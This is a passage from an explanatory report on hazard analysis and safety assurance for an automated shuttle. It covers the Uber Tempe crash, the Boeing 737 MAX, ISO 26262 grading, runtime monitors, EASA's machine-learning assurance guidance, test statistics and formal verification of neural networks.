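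Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by a video she was streaming on her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

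The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a list of broken parts would not have contained this accident. Analysts using STPA look for mistimed actions, which would have led them directly to the braking delay, and their control diagram would have shown that the operator received no signal when the delay began. A search for triggering conditions should have included someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road. This is easy to say in hindsight, and ISO had not yet published its SOTIF standard, but Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks. Its training course prepared operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers during tests. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The people training the operators had therefore identified a hazard that the software's design did not address, and Uber had no dedicated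 safety manager to connect the training with the design.

Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, accounts for jaywalking, and brakes without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

### How the methods compare

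Tempe is one case, and the right questions are obvious once the outcome is known. Giving different methods to comparable teams and counting the hazards they find would provide better evidence, but little evidence of this kind exists. In 2014, Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft wheel brake and compared the results with those of ARP 4761, the established aviation process. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's summary, STPA identified hazards that ARP 4761 had omitted, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations. But Leveson invented STPA, and the comparison covered only one system.

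Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment that asked 21 students at the University of Stuttgart to identify safety requirements for software. The students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time (train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance). They had two hours of training per method and two hours for each task.

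| Method | Average share of the requirements reported | Average share of the requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The STPA groups produced 36% more requirements than the FMEA groups in 23% more time, so the extra time probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But the results come from only three group sessions per method, with students who had little experience of safety analysis.

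The measure itself is a bigger problem. Nobody knew how many requirements each system needed, so the study divided each group's count by the total that all the groups reported. The three averages in the second column add up to 100%, which can happen only if no two groups found the same requirement or if the study counted duplicates separately. In either case, the score measures how many requirements a group listed, so a long list of trivial requirements would score higher than a short list of important ones. The university also develops software for STPA, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, so it has an interest in the method.

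The experiment is therefore weak evidence that STPA finds more of what matters. The case for using STPA on the shuttle rests mainly on how the method works, because it covers situations that the other methods leave out. This is a reason to use it alongside fault trees and FMEA, which cover failures that the shuttle will also have.

### Language models as analysts

STPA is slow because the analyst must consider every control action in several ways, so giving the work to a language model is appealing. Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, action and type of error, which the model must fill in or mark as not applicable. They tried models from five companies on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. The average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 to 183, depending on the model.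 Without an agreed answer to compare against, nobody can tell whether the longer lists were more thorough or just more repetitive. The blank entries also prevent omissions only for what is in the control diagram, and the model drafts that diagram itself and may leave things out.

Studies that checked the quality of the output have had mixed results. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports 70% to 90% accuracy for FMEA, but found that poor system diagrams markedly reduced it. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, though it makes sense that models do better when a diagram already lists the parts.

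The largest of these tests is in *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,000 hazard analyses from car industry projects and tested nine models on 1,000 of them. The models were good at naming the people at risk, with scores close to the maximum of 1. No model scored above 0.2 for describing how the accident would unfold in the given situation. In one example, the engineers described a car accelerating downhill towards another vehicle 33 m ahead. The model described a straight road and left out the distance, although both slope and distance affect whether a driver could avoid the crash. The models were also poor at grading the hazards. All 3,000 cases concern one malfunction, unintended acceleration or torque, and the researchers supplied it in the question, so the test does not show whether a model can find a hazard that nobody has mentioned.

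Comparisons with human experts are less discouraging. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to apply STPA to an emergency brake and concluded that it was unreliable alone but might outperform human experts if its collaboration with people was carefully designed. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, found that a structured workflow improved on an off-the-shelf model and took experts less time than a traditional workshop, but the resulting list was still less complete than one from experts alone. These studies used older models than the best available in December 2026, so the results may understate what is now possible.

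*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) describes a risk that a better model would not remove. An engineer who starts from a model's list of hazards may spend most of the time checking it and little time looking for what it lacks. Siddique estimates, from judgement rather than measurement, that checking takes 60% to 70% of the effort. The proposed remedy is for engineers to do their own analysis first and only then ask the model for gaps, which adds little work. For the shuttle, this would keep the model's wide coverage without letting its first draft determine where the engineers look.

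### Why nobody can prove the list complete

A hazard analysis can be complete only relative to the list or diagram it starts from. An analyst can show that an FMEA covers every part on the parts list, or that an STPA covers every action in the control diagram. Neither check shows that the list or diagram includes everything that matters on a public road. Siddique argues that nobody can verify before deployment that an analysis has found every failure that could lead to harm, and that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system.

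This disagreement can help estimate how many hazards remain unfound. Suppose two teams analyse the shuttle separately, and one finds 40 hazards and the other 30, with 24 in common, making 46 in all. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations, and their formula gives a total of 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50 hazards, which suggests that about four are still missing. But the formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Both teams will probably miss hazards that are hard to imagine, so the true number is likely to be higher.

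The developer therefore also needs protections against hazards nobody has listed. The shuttle's backup sensor can trigger braking for any solid object in its path without first identifying it. In Tempe, the ADS treated unidentified objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way.

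## Grading hazards and designing protections

After listing the shuttle's hazards, analysts grade each one to set its integrity level. The scales for cars and aircraft differ, but on both, the grade can depend on how people will respond to a failure.

### Three scores for road vehicles

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, scores a hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0, for no injuries, to S3, for life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0, for harm that people can generally avoid, to C3, for harm that is difficult or impossible to avoid.

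Together, the three scores determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. The standard lists every combination in a table, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the shortcut of adding the scores. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the total is below 7 or any score is zero, ordinary quality management is enough.

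| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle does not brake for a person in its path | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | D |
| The same, with an attentive driver at the pedals | S3 | E4 | C2 | 9 | C |
| The shuttle brakes at full force for no reason | S1 | E4 | C3 | 8 | B |

A small child might not survive being hit at 30 km/h, though many adults would, so severity is S3. People may cross anywhere on the route, so exposure is E4. Nobody on board can brake, so controllability is C3. The last row assumes that a standing passenger falls and is moderately injured.

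An ASIL covers only malfunctions. If the detector misses a child when nothing is broken, ISO 21448 applies instead, and it assigns no integrity level. The child is in the same danger either way, so the developer would be unwise to treat the second case less strictly.

### Controllability without a driver

In *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for the US road safety regulator, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) found no clear guidance in the standard on controllability for vehicles that never rely on a driver. They chose C3, a cautious rating, because such a vehicle may have no steering wheel or pedals and no rule requires another system that could step in.

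The quoted definition covers the reactions of all "the persons involved", including people near the vehicle. A developer could therefore argue that the shuttle deserves a better score because pedestrians can jump out of the way. Some can, but the shuttle will also meet toddlers and people with walking frames, who may not be able to.

Scoring C3 raises grades throughout the vehicle. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) points out that parts taken from an ordinary vehicle then need a new analysis, because they must meet higher grades than they were designed for. If the shuttle's brakes come from a minibus, for example, their designers may have counted on a driver to notice a weak pedal.

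Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose two measures for rating controllability without a driver. Transferability is how reliably the vehicle can hand control to a fallback and reach a safe stop in the time available, from T0 (seamless) to T3 (no working fallback). Predictability is how well people nearby can anticipate what the vehicle will do, from P0 (most predictable) to P3 (least). The controllability score is the transferability number plus one point for P2 or two for P3, capped at 3.

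Suppose the shuttle's fallback can always stop it in its lane but cannot always get it to a lay-by, which is roughly T2. If pedestrians can read its movements well (P1), the score is C2, which would correspond to ASIL C. If it tends to brake, release and brake again, so that some people misjudge it (P2), the score returns to C3.

Shinde and colleagues offer this score as supporting evidence and do not propose relaxing the ASIL when the score is good. They also forbid counting a fallback twice. If the shuttle's backup sensor has already earned a better controllability score, it cannot also count as one of the protections that the resulting grade requires. The restriction is sensible but removes much of the proposal's practical benefit, because the developer needs the sensor more as a protection. C3 remains the safer choice for now, because the scoring rule is only illustrative, nobody has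 calibrated it against real hazardous events, and the paper, which dates from June 2026, has drawn little visible response.

### Severity in aviation and industry

In aviation, severity alone determines both the development assurance level (DAL) and how often a failure is allowed to occur. The table shows the frequency limits from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) and adds the usual DAL for each severity.

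| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to be reliable | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | 10⁻³ | D |

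The failure rate applies to random hardware failures, while the DAL applies to design errors, including those in software, for which the aviation guidelines deliberately set no rate. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expects regulators to require both for learned components. A network's mistakes are design errors, but engineers can also measure how often they occur.

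Aviation has no separate score for controllability, but engineers may consider the pilots' ability to notice and correct a failure when they grade the severity of its effects. In Pai's example, a network detects "No Entry" signs during taxiing and warns the crew. Its failure counts as minor because the pilots are also looking for the signs. The same network would need a higher grade on an aircraft without pilots.

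General industry and railways use safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, based on how much risk a protection has to remove. For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 allows fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and each higher level is ten times stricter. These grades don't convert neatly into ASILs. The shuttle's target of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour falls in the range for SIL 1, yet its pedestrian hazard is ASIL D. The SIL would depend on the collision rate the town is willing to tolerate, which is not a factor in the ASIL.

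### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, followed from a hazard grade that relied on pilots to react quickly. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some extreme manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

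The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had graded a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". Boeing assumed, according to The Columbian, that pilots would respond within four seconds, but it had evidence that some would not. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and found the result "catastrophic". In an email on 1 November, quoted by Fortune (2020), one employee told another that "the reaction time was long". From 2015, Boeing's internal records listed a typical reaction time of about four seconds, but also included the finding that a reaction slower than ten seconds would be catastrophic.

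The grade also affected the design. The FAA does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic condition, but it does not apply this rule to major conditions, so MCAS could rely on a single sensor. In December 2015, a Boeing employee with authority to do certification work for the FAA asked whether relying on one sensor made MCAS vulnerable. The following June, another employee wrongly told a colleague that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor's reading was faulty.

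The FAA knew about MCAS but lacked much of this information. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS to people outside the company as an addition to an existing function, because emphasising that it was new might mean "greater certification and training impact". On 30 March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS activate at lower speeds. About three hours later, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who approved the request did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether the chief technical pilot did.

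Boeing also made MCAS more powerful that year. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports that Boeing sent the FAA no documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew of it, but key certification engineers did not. The Columbian reports that Boeing did not share its revised hazard assessments, and that the safety assessment it did submit left out key assumptions about how pilots would react. Boeing never told the FAA about the ten-second test, though no rule specifically required it to.

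On 29 October 2018, false sensor data made MCAS activate more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610 while the pilots tried to counteract it. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, false data from the same type of sensor triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157.

Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that an unfinished FAA review found Boeing had met every certification requirement. The review also implied that both Boeing and the FAA had made faulty assumptions about pilots' reactions. Boeing later changed MCAS to use two sensors. The FAA's 2024 guidance, which Congress influenced after the crashes, advises manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a warning and have time to act on it, and to change the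 system if they will not. This verification depends on honest testing, and staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during the MAX's recertification.

### Dividing the grade between two channels

The shuttle has no pilot to intervene, so its design has to provide all the protection against a missed pedestrian. The learned detector can't meet ASIL D alone, because engineers cannot trace its behaviour to written requirements and it makes too many mistakes. Suppose tests show that the fault tree's estimates are too optimistic and that the main channel (the detector and the software that acts on its output) misses a pedestrian 10⁻³ times per hour. That is 500 times the target rate, or 60 misses a year across the fleet.

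ISO 26262 allows a developer to split a safety requirement between independent parts of the system, a practice called decomposition. Two parts at ASIL B, or one at ASIL C and one at ASIL A, can together satisfy an ASIL D requirement. Aviation also allows two independent parts at DAL B to replace one at DAL A. ISO 26262 also permits pairing one part at ASIL D with another that has only ordinary quality management. The last option suits a learned component best, but the ASIL D part must then be able to prevent the hazard by itself.

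That part is often a runtime monitor, a simpler function that checks the complex one and takes over when it crosses a limit. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an early version, the simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It combines a complex controller for normal use, a simple one that engineers can verify thoroughly, and logic that switches between them. The logic must switch while the simple controller can still keep the system safe. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, describes a similar arrangement. The complex function needs less assurance if a well-assured monitor can detect a problem and hand over to a well-assured recovery function.

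On the shuttle, the backup obstacle sensor can serve as the monitor. The shuttle needs about 7 m to stop from 30 km/h, so the monitor could brake for any solid object within 10 m in its path, unless the ADS is already braking. Engineers can check this rule thoroughly because it depends only on distance, speed and direction. But the monitor can't stop the shuttle in time if someone steps out 4 m ahead, and it won't brake for the woman hesitating at the edge of the lane, because she is not yet in the shuttle's path.

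### When both channels fail together

Suppose the developer has improved the monitor so that it fails only once in every 1,000 demands. If its failures are independent of the main channel's, the rate at which both miss a pedestrian is:

10⁻³ per hour × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is half the target, and equals about one such miss every 17 years across the fleet. But suppose that 5% of the main channel's misses have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as heavy spray. Those misses alone occur at this rate:

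0.05 × 10⁻³ per hour = 5×10⁻⁵ per hour

The other 95% add just under 10⁻⁶, for a total of about 5.1×10⁻⁵ per hour. This rate is about 25 times the target and amounts to about three misses a year.

A more reliable monitor would barely help, because nearly all of the total comes from the shared causes. Even if the monitor failed only once in 10,000 demands, the total would still be about 5×10⁻⁵. To meet the target with the original monitor, the developer would have to reduce the shared fraction from 5% to about 0.1%. No realistic test could measure such a small fraction directly, since even 1,000 recorded misses would contain only about one with a shared cause, so the developer has to rely mainly on arguments about the design.

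The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Its examples of common causes include lost power, leaking fluids, a sensor that supplies several systems, and mistakes in requirements or maintenance. For the shuttle, a monitor that uses radar would still work when low sun blinds the camera, and separate power supplies would help too. Neither would correct a shared mistake in the requirements. If both teams assume that everyone on the route is at least 80 cm tall, both channels may miss a crawling toddler.

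A monitor can also break without anyone noticing. One way to satisfy the FAA is to keep the monitor's failure rate multiplied by the time between checks at or below 0.001. Suppose the monitor's hardware fails 10⁻⁴ times per hour. Each shuttle runs for about 250 hours a month, so a monthly check gives 0.025, which is 25 times the limit. A self-test every morning leaves about eight hours of service between checks and gives 0.0008, which is just within the limit.

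### False alarms

Making a monitor more sensitive is the easiest way to make it miss fewer people, but also causes more needless braking. Suppose the monitor checks the road ten times a second and wrongly detects an obstacle once in a million checks. The fleet makes 2.16 billion checks a year, so the shuttles would make 2,160 needless emergency stops, or about six a day. If one stop in 1,000 seriously injured a standing passenger, the stops would injure about two passengers a year. The town's target would not include these injuries, because it covers only collisions.

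One remedy is to brake only after two consecutive detections. This delays braking by a tenth of a second, during which the shuttle travels 0.8 m at top speed. It works well against random electrical noise, which rarely lasts for two checks, but poorly against a metal manhole cover that reflects radar each time. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe shows how dangerous a longer delay can be. Under the FAA's guidance, manufacturers must assess nuisance alerts as well as missed failures.

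### Reaching a safe state

A monitor also needs a safe action to take when it takes control. Brewer and colleagues distinguish fail-safe designs, which detect a fault and move to a safe state, from fail-operational designs, which keep their essential functions after a first fault. A fail-safe design may need only two controllers, because the vehicle can stop when their outputs differ without determining which is correct.

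An aircraft can't stop in flight, so if two flight computers disagree, it needs a third computer or some other way to identify the faulty one. Its recovery function must also be able to keep it flying, perhaps for hours, until it can land. Garmin's Emergency Autoland is one such function, and it needs a complete landing system.

The shuttle lies in between. It can stop in a couple of seconds, but if the nearest lay-by is 100 m away, reaching it at 30 km/h takes 12 seconds, and the steering and brakes have to work throughout. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* concludes that an ADS needs redundancy in most of its elements so that no single fault can prevent a safe stop.

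The place where an automated vehicle stops may not be safe. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) describe the "minimal risk condition" that regulations require as merely the least risky state available. They list nearly 30 reasons why a vehicle might have to stop, from sensor faults and flash ice to passengers' misbehaviour, and find little in the rules about what should happen next. A shuttle with a failed sensor may need a tow, whereas one that stopped for fog can continue when the fog clears.

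### Remote staff as a safeguard

The control-room operator can help a stranded shuttle but cannot react in time if the shuttle fails to detect a pedestrian. Brewer and colleagues cite studies suggesting that drivers may need about ten seconds to refocus on the road after automated driving. If a remote operator took as long, a shuttle at top speed would travel 83 m before the operator responded. A developer who used the operator to justify a better controllability score would repeat Boeing's mistake, with less time to respond and a video link between the operator and the shuttle.

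Remote staff are better suited to slower decisions, but Kröger and Brettin doubt that people will make even these reliably. An operator may have little to do for hours and then suddenly have to understand an unfamiliar situation from incomplete data, perhaps while responsible for several vehicles. Kröger and Brettin consider errors likely, although experience should reduce them.

The phone link is also a potential common cause of failure. If the network fails, shuttles that need the operator's confirmation cannot move, and the operator cannot see them. When the connection returns, all 20 may need help at once. At three minutes each, a single operator would take an hour to clear them, and one of them might be blocking an ambulance. The developer therefore needs staff who can reach the vehicles in person, and stopping places that keep the road clear without anyone's help.

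## Verifying components that learn from data

With the runtime monitor, the developer can claim lower reliability for the shuttle's learned detector. If each shuttle has to brake for someone once every ten hours, a main channel that misses a pedestrian 10⁻³ times per hour misses one person in 100. This rate is much easier to demonstrate than the one in 10,000 assumed in the fault tree, but the developer still has to demonstrate it, and the established methods for airborne software don't measure how often a program gives the wrong answer.

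### Why code coverage fails

DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A software, and 30 of them require checking by someone other than the author. Developers write tests from the requirements, then use code coverage to look for gaps.

Level A uses a strict measure called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, the shuttle's monitor brakes if an object is within 10 m, the object is in the shuttle's path and the ADS is not already braking. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough. In one test, all three conditions are true, so the monitor should brake. Each of the other three tests makes one condition false, so the monitor should not brake. If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", at least one test would fail.

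A very small network shows why this doesn't work for learned behaviour. Its inputs are an object's height in metres and speed in metres per second. The first neuron outputs the height minus 1, or zero if the result is negative. The second does the same with the speed. The network reports a pedestrian if the two outputs add up to more than 0.5.

| Object | Height | Speed | First neuron | Second neuron | Total | Pedestrian? |
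|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing adult | 1.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Drifting plastic bag | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | No |
| Walking toddler | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |

Suppose the developer tests only the adult and the bag. Both results are correct, and the two tests run every line of code and produce both outcomes of every decision. Each decision has only one condition, so the tests also satisfy MC/DC. Yet the network misses the toddler, who scores lower than the bag. If the first neuron subtracted 0.4 from the height instead of 1, the toddler would score 0.6 and the network would detect her. The mistake is in that number, so correcting it would change neither the code nor its coverage.

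In *DeepXplore* (2017), Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage instead of line coverage. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates. Testing the adult and the bag still gives 100% coverage, since each activates one of the two neurons. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that pushing tests towards higher neuron coverage exposed fewer defects and produced less natural images. Measuring coverage of the inputs is more informative, and aviation regulators have moved towards this approach.

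### Requirements and checks for the data

The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, introduces "learning assurance", which focuses less on code and more on data and training. It turns the usual V-shaped process into a W. The first V goes from the learned component's requirements down through data and training, then up to a verified model. The second goes down to the computer that will run the model, then up to tests of the complete system. Conventional methods still apply to the requirements and tests at the top of the W, and to the ordinary software around the model.

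The developer begins by writing requirements for the data as well as for the component. The data requirements cover where the data came from, how accurate the labels must be and how to prevent corruption in storage. For the shuttle, one requirement might be that every image comes from the type of camera the shuttles carry, mounted at the same height above the road. EASA lists a change of camera between development and service as a source of bias.

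Next, the developer checks whether the data are complete, meaning that they include every kind of situation in the domain. One method is to divide the range of each parameter into bands and count the images in each combination. Six parameters with five bands each gave 15,625 combinations, so collecting 100 images of each would require about 1.6 million images. Four more parameters would raise the number of combinations to 9.8 million. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) identifies this growth as a significant obstacle to showing that a domain has no gaps. Some features don't fit into bands; EASA notes, for example, that nobody can list every possible background in an image.

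The data must also be representative, with situations in the proportions found in operation. This can conflict with completeness. If 0.1% of crossings involve a child in low sun, a representative set of 10,000 crossings contains about ten such cases, too few for training or testing. The developer can collect extra examples, but must then give them less weight when estimating the overall miss rate.

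The test labels also need checking. Suppose the people who label the images overlook one pedestrian in 1,000, usually someone in dark clothing at night. If the detector misses the same person, the test counts the result as correct. The detector could miss up to one pedestrian in 1,000 without the test showing it, so the test couldn't support a claim that the detector misses only one in 10,000.

The developer divides the data into three sets. The network learns from the training set, and the developer uses the validation set to choose between versions and the test set to measure the finished model's performance. EASA says that for safety-related uses the test set should share no data point with the others. A developer could satisfy this rule by splitting alternate frames of one video between the training and test sets, even though the frames show the same person in the same place. Reserving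 whole days or whole streets for the test set would be safer.

### From training to the shuttle's computer

Before training starts, the developer sets acceptable levels of performance and robustness. During training, the developer records how the errors fall and checks that the process is repeatable. Suppose two training runs use the same images but different random starting weights, and one detector misses 0.8% of pedestrians while the other misses 3%. The better result would be partly due to luck, so the developer couldn't rely on the next run to match it.

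After choosing a model, the developer measures its performance on the test set. If the result is poor, the developer can add images and train again, but EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set. A developer who makes ten attempts and keeps the one with the best test score has used the test set to choose a model, so the score is likely to be too favourable and the developer needs new test data.

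The trained model then has to run on the shuttle. Developers often remove connections from a network or round its weights to fewer digits so that it fits on a smaller computer. Suppose this changes each detection score by up to 0.01, and the detector reports a pedestrian at any score above 0.50. If one pedestrian in 500 scores between 0.50 and 0.51, the miss rate could rise by as much as 0.2 percentage points. EASA therefore requires developers to assess how each conversion affects the model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, testing separate pieces of software or hardware can't show that the installed model matches the trained one, so engineers have to compare the two after integration.

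In the last step, an independent reviewer checks whether the operating conditions and data sets were appropriate and whether the tests of the trained model were complete. For the shuttle, the reviewer might notice that every night-time image came from streets with new white lamps, while part of the route still has dim orange ones.

EASA doesn't consider this process strong enough for the most critical functions. In aircraft, it initially accepts only level C or D for components trained on labelled examples, and only level D for those trained on unlabelled data. It also forbids developers from treating part of a learned component as less critical and giving it a lower level.

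### What a test score can support

A test result is easy to misread when a system sees the same object many times. The safety analysis for Pai's "No Entry" sign detector allows it to fail on 4×10⁻⁴ of flights. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai halves this figure to 2×10⁻⁴ per sign, or one failure in 5,000 signs.

The system examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches. If one detection in 12 were enough and the misses were independent, the network could miss 49% of the images, because 0.49¹² is about 2×10⁻⁴, or one in 5,000. But images taken moments apart are nearly identical, and a frozen network always produces the same output for the same image. If glare that hides the sign in one image always hides it in all 12, the network can miss only one image in 5,000. In practice the requirement lies between these extremes, and it is stricter if the system needs several detections before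 it warns the crew.

The shuttle's developer should therefore count crossings rather than images. A four-second crossing filmed at 30 images a second provides 120 images but only one independent test. Suppose the main channel misses 80 of 10,000 independent crossings, or 0.8%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to just under 1.0%, so the result narrowly supports the claim of one in 100. Supporting the fault tree's claim of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence would require about 30,000 crossings without a miss.

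A system with a good overall score can have a high miss rate for a small group. If 100 of the 10,000 crossings involve wheelchair users and the system misses none of them, the true miss rate for wheelchair users could still be as high as 3%. The developer would need about 300 such crossings without a miss to bring this upper limit down to 1%.

The score also depends on the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose the system misses 0.5% of people in daylight and 5% at dusk. If 10% of the test crossings are at dusk, the overall miss rate is 0.95%. In winter, when 30% of crossings might be at dusk, the same system would miss 1.85%, so the test result would no longer describe its performance in service.

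### How loose the theoretical bounds are

EASA also asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse a model could perform on new data than on its training data. One bound in the concept paper is:

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. The term d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of examples that models of this type could sort into two classes in every possible way. For neural networks, it generally grows with the number of weights.

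Take a small network with a VC dimension of 10,000, a million training images and δ = 0.05. The bound is:

√[(10,000 × ln 200 + ln 20) / 1,000,000] ≈ 0.23

If the network missed 1% of pedestrians during training, the theory would guarantee only that it misses no more than 24% of new ones. Reducing that 23-point gap to one point would take about 1.2 billion images. With a VC dimension of 10 million, which is more realistic for a camera-based detector, it would take about 1.2 trillion. The network may perform far better than the theory can guarantee.

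EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large models unless there is an unreasonable amount of data. It suggests using a large separate test set instead, because the resulting bound does not depend on the model's complexity. With 10,000 independent test crossings, a standard inequality gives 95% confidence that the true miss rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the measured one. The confidence interval above is narrower because it accounts for how few misses there were, so for the shuttle the theoretical bound adds almost nothing to a good test.

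Both kinds of bound assume that the data reflect the mix of conditions the component will meet in service, so the developer would not learn about the dim orange lamps from either.

### Robustness tests

Developers test robustness by looking for inputs that make a model fail. EASA distinguishes stability, which concerns small changes such as sensor noise, from robustness in adverse conditions such as snow or fog. The developer also has to test inputs from outside the domain and "adversarial" inputs designed to cause mistakes. An optimisation program can search for adversarial inputs by changing an image slightly, checking whether the detector's score falls, and repeating the changes that lower it most.

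To test the shuttle's pedestrian detector, engineers might take images in which it finds every pedestrian and add noise, raindrops and glare. If a small smear on the lens makes it miss someone, they have found a definite weakness. A pass is harder to interpret, because simulated raindrops may not distort an image as real ones do, and the test covers only the changes the engineers chose. They can add the images the detector failed on to its training data, but this may only teach the network to cope with that kind of smear.

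Explanations of individual results can help engineers choose what to test. A heat map, for example, marks the parts of an image that most affected the output. If the marks fall on the stripes of a pedestrian crossing instead of the person, the detector may have learned that people appear near stripes. The engineers should then test the detector on images of people crossing elsewhere. A heat map that marks the person is much weaker evidence that the detector works in general, because it describes only one image.

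### Formal proof and the ACAS Xu networks

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that testing can't cover every input. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. For example, the tiny network above detects every object taller than 1.5 m at any speed, because the first neuron's output is then more than 0.5 and the second neuron's output is never negative, so it can't reduce the total. But the proof covers only the property that the engineer chose, and the same network also reports every tall lamp post as a pedestrian.

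The best-known proofs of this kind concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers calculated the best manoeuvre for a very large number of situations and stored the results in tables of about two gigabytes. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the tables in about three megabytes. Each network had 300 hidden neurons and took five numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds.

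Every hidden neuron is either active or outputs zero, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2×10⁹⁰) activation patterns. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a solver that avoids examining most of them separately. They used it to check ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. One property was that a network would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close, directly ahead and approaching. The solver could prove that a property held or produce an input that violated it, although some checks took hours and a few ran out of time.

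ACAS Xu suited this method because each input had a physical meaning and the tables already defined the right answers. The shuttle's developer has neither advantage. Pedestrians have no definition in terms of pixels, so nobody can state "the detector finds everyone" as a property to verify.

Engineers can instead prove that a small change to a particular image will not alter the result. For claims of this kind, the number of weights is a poor guide to what they can prove. In 2022, VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, included problems based on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. These problems concerned small changes to individual images, so the claims were far narrower than those about ACAS Xu. EASA's concept paper likewise describes formal methods as promising but apparently limited to local evaluations.

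Suppose the shuttle's developer proves that brightening or darkening any pixel by up to 1% would not make the shuttle miss the pedestrian in any of 10,000 test images. The proof covers far more variations than anyone could test, but it doesn't show that the shuttle will detect a pedestrian in a new image. It also holds on the shuttle's computer only if rounding the weights hasn't invalidated it. Proof is more useful for the monitor's simple braking rule.

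### Three other documents

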